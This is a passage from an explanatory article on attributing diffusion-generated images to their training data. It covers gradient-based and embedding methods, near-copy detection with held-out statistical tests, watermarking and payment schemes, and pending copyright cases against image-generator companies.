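Owl images could have influenced that picture, since Stable Diffusion used the whole prompt to make it. But AbU+ adjusts only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture, which might exaggerate the importance of words. The choice of layers can't be the whole explanation, because AbU+ adjusted the same kind of layers for MS COCO, where image features were more useful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge they can't confirm whether the rankings reflect true influence at this scale.

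### Training without a shortlist of look-alikes

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* describes a way to avoid choosing candidates by resemblance. A teacher method takes 128 training images at a time and scores every pair by comparing gradients. A small added network then learns to turn the generator's activations, the numbers computed while it processes an image, into embeddings whose similarities rank the pairs in the same order. Stable Attribution's search lacked this training step. Images of a teapot and an aquarium can therefore receive a score even if no similarity search would match them.

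The researchers removed the top 2% of training images for each of 20 outputs, retrained the generator without any of those images, and generated the outputs again. The table shows how reliably these removals changed the outputs more than random removals did. A score of 0.5 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (artworks) | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
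| DINO similarity | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Trained embedding | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Its gradient teacher | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The trained embedding did much better than either similarity search on the first two collections. On MS COCO, its lead over DINO was smaller than the standard error, and DINO did better when the researchers measured the change with CLIP alone. CLIP was at a disadvantage on the artworks because its lists for the 20 outputs overlapped more, so its removals covered 21% of the collection, compared with 30% for the trained embedding.

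The embedding's rankings correlated with the teacher's at 0.86 to 0.89, although it was trained only on pairs of training images and not on generated ones. The embedding doesn't show whether an image helped or harmed, because the teacher's score is a squared quantity that can't be negative. It also works only for the generator and training set it learned from.

Looking at the top results wouldn't have revealed these differences in performance. For a generated picture of a skateboarder, every method, including CLIP and DINO, returned skateboarding scenes. According to the paper, such plausible results are not evidence of faithful attribution.

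### Searching compressed gradients

A program can also search gradients directly, without training an embedding to imitate a teacher. The main obstacle is the gradients' size. *DMin* (Lin, Lao and Zhao, 2024) used Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has about two billion weights. Storing its gradients for 9,288 training images at five noise levels would have taken 339 terabytes. The paper's method reduced this to 726 megabytes by shuffling the numbers in each gradient, randomly reversing some of their signs, and adding them together in groups.

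Suppose a gradient is (3, −1, 2, 4). Shuffling it might give (2, 3, 4, −1), and reversing the second sign gives (2, −3, 4, −1). Adding the numbers in pairs leaves (−1, 3). The program uses the same shuffle and sign changes for every image, so the dot product of two compressed gradients is a reasonable estimate of the dot product of the original gradients. DMin reduces two billion numbers to 4,096 at each noise level. Once it has the compressed gradient of a generated image, it can find the training images with the most similar gradients in a fraction of a second.

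DMin rescales each gradient to length 1 before compressing it, because a few very large gradients would otherwise dominate the results. It also leaves out H. In the simple classifier of handwritten digits, these two choices would reduce influence to the cosine similarity of the images, with a sign that depends on whether their labels match. Gradients from a large generator contain much more information, but searching them still doesn't give a full estimate of influence.

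The researchers considered retraining such large models impractical, so they fine-tuned the generator on six collections and checked whether DMin's top results came from the same collection as the prompt. On average, 89% of the top five results came from the matching collection for flowers, 85% for Lego sets and 97% for Magic playing cards.

These results show that DMin can find the right kind of image, but a good similarity search could also match one Magic card to others. The paper reports that CLIP found no flower pictures in its top 100, which is hard to believe because CLIP is good at recognising subjects and even a random list of 100 would usually include one or two. This suggests a problem with the comparison, so DMin's apparent advantage over CLIP isn't reliable. Serrà and colleagues argue that indirect tests don't address attribution itself, and that the only reliable check is to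 retrain without the chosen images.

### Tracing one part of an image

The owner of a cartoon character may want to know which training images taught a generator to draw that character, not which ones influenced the whole picture. For a pencil drawing of Pikachu, most influence estimators may rank only pencil drawings at the top. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to trace the character and the style separately.

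Their method compares the generator's predictions for the prompts "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". The difference represents what the word "Pikachu" adds. The method then calculates two gradients. One shows which changes to the weights would strengthen that difference, and the other shows which changes would move the generator's predictions towards a particular training image, z. The influence formula compares them:

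score(z) = g(Pikachu)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The program compresses the gradients and approximates H, as in TRAK. A high score means that learning to reproduce z would also tend to strengthen Pikachu in the picture.

The researchers tested this on a generator trained on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, but no red triangles. They asked it for red triangles. When they traced the shape, 80% of the top ten training images were triangles, and when they traced the colour, 90% were red. D-TRAK, which gives one ranking for the whole image, returned only blue triangles, so it identified sources for the shape but none for the colour. When the training set did contain the requested combination, D-TRAK got both right, because images that matched the whole output also contained each part of it.

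A similar test used photographs of faces and left all smiling men in glasses out of the training set. For generated faces that combined all three features, an average of 97% of the top results contained the feature being traced, compared with 67% for the best whole-image method.

Park and colleagues also adapted the customization benchmark by keeping Stable Diffusion's weights fixed and learning only a vector for the new word. Concept-TRAK was much better than other influence estimators at finding the exemplars among 100,000 other images. But these exemplars had never changed the generator's weights, so the test is weak evidence that the method can find images that did. Some of the gain came from reducing the randomness in the gradients and rescaling them, rather than from isolating the concept. In a smaller test on 48 images, these two changes raised the proportion of exemplars found from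 34% to 96%.

None of these tests removed the top-ranked images and retrained the generator. Park and colleagues give a good reason for not using the usual test on random halves of the data. If half the photographs show glasses, many of those photographs will remain after a large removal, and the generator will still learn to draw glasses. Park and colleagues instead checked whether the top results contained the concept, but a search for pictures of glasses could pass that test without measuring influence.

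This check can also count a real influence as a mistake. When Park and colleagues traced "jaguar" in pictures from Stable Diffusion, only 19% of the top results contained jaguars, compared with 93% for "cat". Some of the others showed tigers. They suggest that the generator may have learned to draw jaguars partly from images of similar, more common animals. If so, some of the tiger images were real influences, but only a removal test could show which.

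## What a close match can prove

Retraining the generator without the tiger pictures would show whether it learned to draw jaguars from them, but outsiders can rarely retrain a commercial generator. They can still search for look-alike training images. The search gives strong evidence when it shows that the generated image is a near-copy, meaning that it reproduces a particular training image almost exactly.

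### How researchers found near-copies

In 2023, two research groups found near-copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues generated images from 9,000 captions chosen at random from the model's training data, then searched for the training image closest to each one. About 170 of the generated images (1.88%) had a similarity score above 0.5, and the researchers saw a significant amount of copying among them.

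They defined copying broadly, counting any object or background that appeared identically in a training image, apart from changes such as cropping or recolouring. They also searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so they missed some copies. Stable Diffusion could reproduce *The Scream*, for example, but the painting wasn't in the part of the training set they searched.

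Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a stricter definition, based on the difference between pixels:

distance(a, b) = √[ Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d ]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values at the same position in the two images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. A generated image counted as a copy if its distance from a training image was at most 0.15. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG puts it at a distance of about 0.02 from the original. A recognisable generated picture of Barack Obama didn't count, because even the nearest training image was more than 0.3 away.

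Researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally leads to a different picture, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected that the generator had memorised a training image and checked the training set for it. They found 94 training images that met their definition, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109.

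That is roughly the one-in-a-million rate Dai and Gifford quote for near-copies, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often an ordinary user will get one. The 109 are distinct training images, and the method looked for at least ten copies of each, so the number of copies was probably much higher. But the researchers also chose captions especially likely to produce copies. The 1.88% figure isn't comparable, because it includes pictures that copied only a sofa or a background.

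Duplicates in the training set make near-copies more likely. The training images that Somepalli and colleagues matched with a similarity above 0.5 appeared 34 times on average, compared with 12 times for a random image. But duplication isn't essential. When Nasr and colleagues tested Imagen, a Google generator, on 500 unusual training images, it reproduced three that appeared only once in its training set.

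Developers have since reduced the problem by removing duplicates. In tests for Stable Diffusion 3, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that small models produced about a fifth as many potential copies when near-duplicates were removed from their training set. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) notes that exact copies are much rarer in newer models trained on data without duplicates. It therefore tests Stable Diffusion 2 only for copied templates, which are layouts that many training images share.

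The size of the training set matters too. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small generators on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images and generated 500 images from each. With 100 training images, 483 of the 500 were copies. With 500 training images, 103 were copies, and with 1,000, only two to six were. Training on those 1,000 images for three times as long raised the number to 24.

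### Why copy detection needs its own embedding

Somepalli and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion's training images with SSCD, an encoder designed for copy detection. SSCD is trained to place altered versions of one image, such as a crop and a recoloured version, close together and to separate them from other images. It treats two photographs of the same tower as different images, whereas CLIP tends to place them close together.

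The researchers compared ten encoders on artificial copies and on ordinary image retrieval. The table gives some of the scores for SSCD and CLIP, out of 100.

| What the encoder had to find | SSCD | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| An image of which half survives, with the rest redrawn by a diffusion model | 99.9 | 47.5 |
| An image of which a fifth survives, with the rest redrawn | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| An image with an object or background altered and pasted into another picture | 67.0 | 20.4 |
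| Other photographs of the same Paris landmark | 45.8 | 68.9 |
| Other photographs of the same toy or product | 53.5 | 73.2 |

CLIP was better at matching different photographs of the same thing, while SSCD was much better at detecting when two images contain part of the same photograph. A high CLIP score may therefore mean only that two pictures show the same landmark.

A copy-detection score still needs a threshold, and researchers choose different ones. Somepalli and colleagues examined matches scoring above 0.5, while *You Don't Need All That Attention* keeps only prompts that score above 0.7, to be sure of strong memorisation. The measure also affects how much copying they find. Majhi and Bagchi studied 1,826 prompts from MemBench, a 2025 collection of prompts known to make Stable Diffusion reproduce training images. Only 39 of the resulting pictures (2.1%) were pixel-by-pixel copies,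 and they reproduced five training images. Most of the other copies reproduced a layout, which SSCD can detect but a pixel comparison often can't.

### Details that could have been different

Two pictures can be almost identical without either being a copy. When Nasr and colleagues looked for pairs of CIFAR-10 images with a very small pixel distance, they mostly found plain blue skies and green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images were about as close. A genuine copy was slightly farther from its nearest training image, at 0.07, but almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away. The researchers therefore looked for a match that was unusually close compared with the next 50 or so. CLIP distances couldn't reliably identify the copies.

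A match in arbitrary details is better evidence than a match in something common, such as a blue sky. Somepalli and colleagues found that when a prompt included the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", about 20% of the generated pictures contained a particular sofa from the training set. Wall art doesn't have to hang above a sofa, let alone that one, so the generator must have learned the sofa from training images that contained it.

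A rough calculation shows how many details must match to make coincidence unlikely. Suppose a picture has 20 independent details, each with two equally likely possibilities. An unrelated picture has about a one in a million chance of matching all 20, so a search through 2.3 billion pictures would find about 2,200 matches by coincidence. With 40 details, the expected number falls to about 0.002. Real details aren't independent, because everyone who photographs the Eiffel Tower from the same lawn gets the same angle. But a near-copy of a photograph also has the same clouds, passers-by and cropping, which coincidence can't reasonably explain.

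A close match shows that the generator learned from the matched work or a copy of it, but not which file it learned from. If a photograph appears on 100 websites, the top search result may be a stranger's repost. If a generated picture matches someone's photograph of Hokusai's *Great Wave*, the shared details may all come from the print itself, which other photographs also show.

Majhi and Bagchi encountered this problem when they tested Stable Diffusion 2 on 197 prompts known to produce copied templates. They compared the generated pictures with the training image that seemed to belong to each prompt. None of those images passed their test for copying, although 1,184 of the 1,576 generated pictures copied some image on the list. When they looked for a match with any listed image, 189 of the 197 prompts passed.

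### Checking a match

The first check is whether the matching image, or a duplicate, was in the training set. If it wasn't, the generator can't have learned from it. Many generators also let users upload a picture as a starting point, so a near-copy could come from an uploaded photograph that the generator never trained on. A tester should therefore try to reproduce the match from the text prompt alone.

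Changing the starting noise shows whether the match was a fluke. If one prompt keeps producing the same composition, the generator has probably memorised it. Changing the prompt can show which words trigger the copy, as with the canvas print and its sofa. But a copy that disappears when the prompt changes may still be real. Majhi and Bagchi identified 36 memorised images with the original MemBench prompts, but only 10 or 11 of them after inserting four random words or numbers into each prompt.

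Counting duplicates shows how many training files the generator could have learned the same picture from, and a removal test has to remove them all. Retraining is practical only for small generators, but the results from those support the inference that a closely matching training image influenced the output. Majhi and Bagchi trained two generators on the same 200 images with different training seeds. The two had 109 copied images in common, compared with 83 expected by chance. Two other generators, trained on almost entirely different images, each copied from its own training set, with no sign that they copied the same images.

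### A worked held-out comparison

It also helps to compare the match with similar images that the generator never saw, called held-out images. Suppose a company trains a generator on a random half of an archive of lighthouse photographs. A photographer then finds a generated lighthouse with an SSCD similarity of 0.62 to a photograph in that half.

The tester searches the other half for the closest match. If that match scores 0.58, the original match is weak evidence, because pictures of lighthouses evidently come that close by chance. If it scores only 0.25, the original match is harder to explain by chance. The two halves need to be the same size, since a larger collection is more likely to contain a close match.

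This still isn't enough if the photographer looked through hundreds of generated lighthouses and picked the most familiar one. The tester therefore generates 12 new pictures from the photograph's caption, with different starting noise, and takes the median of their similarities to the photograph. The tester then does the same for 99 held-out photographs, using each one's own caption, and calculates:

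p = (1 + number of held-out photographs that score at least as high) / (1 + number of held-out photographs)

| Photograph in the training set | Median similarity | Held-out photographs that score as high | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped lighthouse with a fishing boat | 0.55 | 0 of 99 | 0.01 |
| White lighthouse | 0.24 | 30 of 99 | 0.31 |

If the generator had learned nothing special from the striped lighthouse, its score would rank first out of 100 only about 1% of the time. The white lighthouse scored no better than many photographs the generator had never seen, so the test provides no evidence that the generator copied it.

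Each held-out photograph needs its own caption. If the tester compared the 12 pictures of the striped lighthouse with 99 unrelated photographs, the original would usually be the closest match simply because its caption describes it. Majhi and Bagchi tried this version of the test on 2,365 images that Stable Diffusion hadn't memorised, and it wrongly identified 596 of them as memorised.

The held-out photographs must also come from the same source as the training images, ideally through a random split. If they came from a country with different lighthouses, almost any training image would look like an unusually good match. Stable Diffusion has no such split, so Majhi and Bagchi used ordinary training images that it hadn't memorised for comparison. They therefore tested whether the generator reproduces a particular training image more closely than it reproduces a typical one.

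Anyone who tests many photographs also needs a stricter standard, since 1,000 tests would produce about ten results at p = 0.01 by chance. Majhi and Bagchi chose a standard under which, on average, no more than 5% of the images they identified should be false alarms. By that standard, Stable Diffusion had memorised 36 of the 61 MemBench images they could still obtain. MemBench's own rule requires at least one generated picture with a similarity above 0.5. Of the 61 images, 39 met that rule, but only 30 met both standards. Majhi and Bagchi's test used the median similarity, which misses images that the generator copies only occasionally. When they used the highest of 12 similarities instead, they identified about 46.

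### Paying contributors for resemblance

A payment scheme has to divide money for every generated image, including the majority that aren't near-copies. Bria, a company that sells image generators, does this with a similarity search. According to Bria's *Attribution Technology*, the company stores embeddings of all its training images, broken down by concept. When a customer generates or edits a picture, the system compares it with the training images on composition, style, objects, texture, background and foreground. It then calculates a weight for each contribution, which determines how much contributors receive.

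There are good practical arguments for using similarity search to calculate payments. Bria says it adds under 50 milliseconds per picture, whereas the influence estimator AbU+ took hours. Identical pictures always give identical results, which retraining doesn't guarantee. Contributors can also look at the matches and dispute them. For customers who run the generator on their own computers, Bria provides software that logs enough information to calculate payments but not enough to reconstruct the pictures.

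Bria describes the weights as showing which training content "influenced the output". A similarity search can't establish that, because it would credit the same contributors if the same picture had come from a camera. Bria knows what its own generators trained on, but its description doesn't include any test in which removing the credited images changed the output.

Bria's breakdown by concept could credit one image for a teapot and another for its background, which improves on a single score. It still wouldn't credit the aquarium image from which the generator learned how glass bends light. It might also reward people for uploading more of what customers already request. For example, the thousandth photograph of a sunset could have almost no effect on what the generator learns and still earn money whenever someone asked for a sunset.

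Contributors could reasonably accept these terms anyway. A licence can divide money by resemblance, by number of images or equally, as long as everyone knows the rule. A payment for resemblance is misleading only if the company presents it as a measurement of influence.

### Marking the images before training

*ProMark* instead divides the training images into groups, such as the works of each artist, and adds a faint pattern to every image before training. Each group's pattern encodes a different 160-bit code. The generator learns to include these patterns in its pictures, and a decoder reads the bits from a new picture and finds the group with the most similar code.

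The generator doesn't learn this reliably by itself, so the developers had to add a term to the training loss that penalises it for getting the code wrong. Without that term, accuracy in one test fell from 100% to 2%. With it, the decoder identified the requested class for 87% of 10,000 new pictures spanning 1,000 classes of object. The figure was 41% for CLIP similarity and 30% for SSCD, which looks for copies rather than pictures of the same kind of thing. With 65,536 groups, the method's accuracy was still 82%.

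The pattern is an arbitrary detail that someone has added to images on purpose, like the invented streets that some mapmakers used to catch copyists. It is very unlikely to appear in a generated picture by chance, so finding it there is good evidence that the generator trained on the marked images.

*ProMark* calls this causal attribution, which is only partly justified. The added loss teaches the generator which code belongs with which kind of picture. A glass teapot would therefore tend to carry the code for teapots, even if the generator had learned what glass looks like from pictures of aquariums. The developers checked whether the code matched the requested class, but they didn't remove that class from the training set to see how the picture changed.

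The approach also requires choosing the groups in advance, and *ProMark* leaves open how to add new ones later. The patterns slightly reduced image quality, raising FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, from 13.3 to 17.6. Developers can add the patterns by fine-tuning an existing generator, but that can't show what its earlier training images contributed. Melcher, writing in Kaptur, similarly concludes that any reliable record of sources has to exist before training, for example as a signed list of the files and their licences.

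### Two kinds of copying in court

A copyright dispute over a generator can involve two kinds of copying. A company may copy pictures when it downloads and stores them for training, and the generator may later produce a picture that copies one of them. The first can happen without the second, and they require different evidence.

The best evidence of copying during training is a record of the files, and a generated image doesn't have to resemble them. In 2026, for example, the car photography company Evox sued Stability AI, Runway AI and DeviantArt. According to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*, Evox alleges that they used at least 100,000 of its photographs for training without permission. If the records confirm this, the court won't need a generated image that looks like one of those photographs. It may still have to decide whether the law permitted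 the copying, for instance as fair use in the United States.

Resemblance is central to deciding whether an output copies a work. Under US law, a plaintiff without direct evidence of copying can rely on access, meaning that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to copy the work, and on similarities that would be unlikely if the defendant had worked independently. The output must also take enough of what copyright protects, which generally excludes a style or a common subject. A near-copy of a training photograph fits this reasoning well if it passes the checks above, but a nearest match that merely shows the same tower does not.

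### Where the main cases stand

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Syzov (2026), in *Midjourney*, reports that Disney and Universal complain about pictures of characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, while Midjourney argues that training on copyrighted characters is fair use. To show that an output copies Darth Vader, the studios don't need to identify which of many film stills the generator learned his helmet from.

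The studios will soon be able to check the training data. *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), from PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, describes a court order of 29 September 2026 that requires Midjourney to hand over all the images and videos used to train its video generator and versions 4 to 8 of its image generator. The data must include captions and any embeddings that Midjourney has kept, and a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The studios' experts could then confirm that particular images were in the training set and count the duplicates.

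Midjourney has also asked the court to rule out the claim that it contributed to infringement by others. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios oppose this. In October, PayAuthors listed the request as still undecided.

A group of artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway in January 2023, and the case still has no trial date. Under the latest schedule, reported in PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. On 29 September 2027, the judge will hear arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether he can decide any part of the case without a trial.

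The picture agency Getty Images lost most of its UK case against Stability AI in November 2025, but the High Court didn't decide whether training or the outputs had infringed copyright. Getty had dropped those claims by trial, after accepting that it had no evidence of training in the UK (Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*). The remaining copyright question was whether Stable Diffusion itself was an infringing copy. The judge ruled that its weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman, 2025).

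That ruling concerns a third possibility, that the finished model is itself a copy. It doesn't mean a near-copy the model generates would be lawful. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The Court of Appeal hearing is due in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### Could redundancy disprove access?

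Dai and Gifford suggest that their findings could matter in court. They say that if removing a work from the training set leaves an output unchanged, this appears to refute access to that work. They recognise that a company could then avoid copyright protections by collecting enough data. They also describe how a company could produce such outputs deliberately, by generating pictures until it found one with a small counterfactual radius, meaning that no single removal changed it much. Gifford told MIT that companies need to adopt these methods if they want to claim that their outputs don't derive from individual people's work.

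The argument about access seems mistaken. Access means the opportunity to copy, and a company whose generator trained on a picture plainly had that opportunity. The removal test addresses the later question of whether the output depended on that particular file. Suppose a songwriter hears the same song on 100 radio broadcasts. Missing any one broadcast would have made no difference, but the songwriter still had access to the song.

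Melcher objects that the argument gives companies more legal protection the more pictures they take, because each picture then matters less. This is a serious problem for a rule that judges each picture by the effect of removing it alone. The result is also irrelevant to whether a company copied the files for training.

Melcher then advises creators to stop building cases on resemblance, because the nearest match is so often wrong. This advice is sound for ordinary matches but too broad for near-copies. The false attribution rate comes from taking the closest image for every output, however poor the match, whereas a claimant can select an output that reproduces dozens of arbitrary details. Melcher prefers the economic argument that generated pictures flood the market and reduce licensing income. That argument concerns whether training is fair use, and two US judges disagreed about it in June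 2025 in cases about text generators.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that reliable attribution would have helped courts distinguish copying from coincidence, and that the study suggests they will need other methods. The held-out comparison is one such method for near-copies, and it doesn't require identifying the responsible file.

An output with a small counterfactual radius may still be a copy. If a famous photograph appears 100 times in a training set, the generator could reproduce it almost perfectly, and removing any one of those files might not change the output. A company that treated each file as a separate unit could then certify an obvious copy as unattributable.
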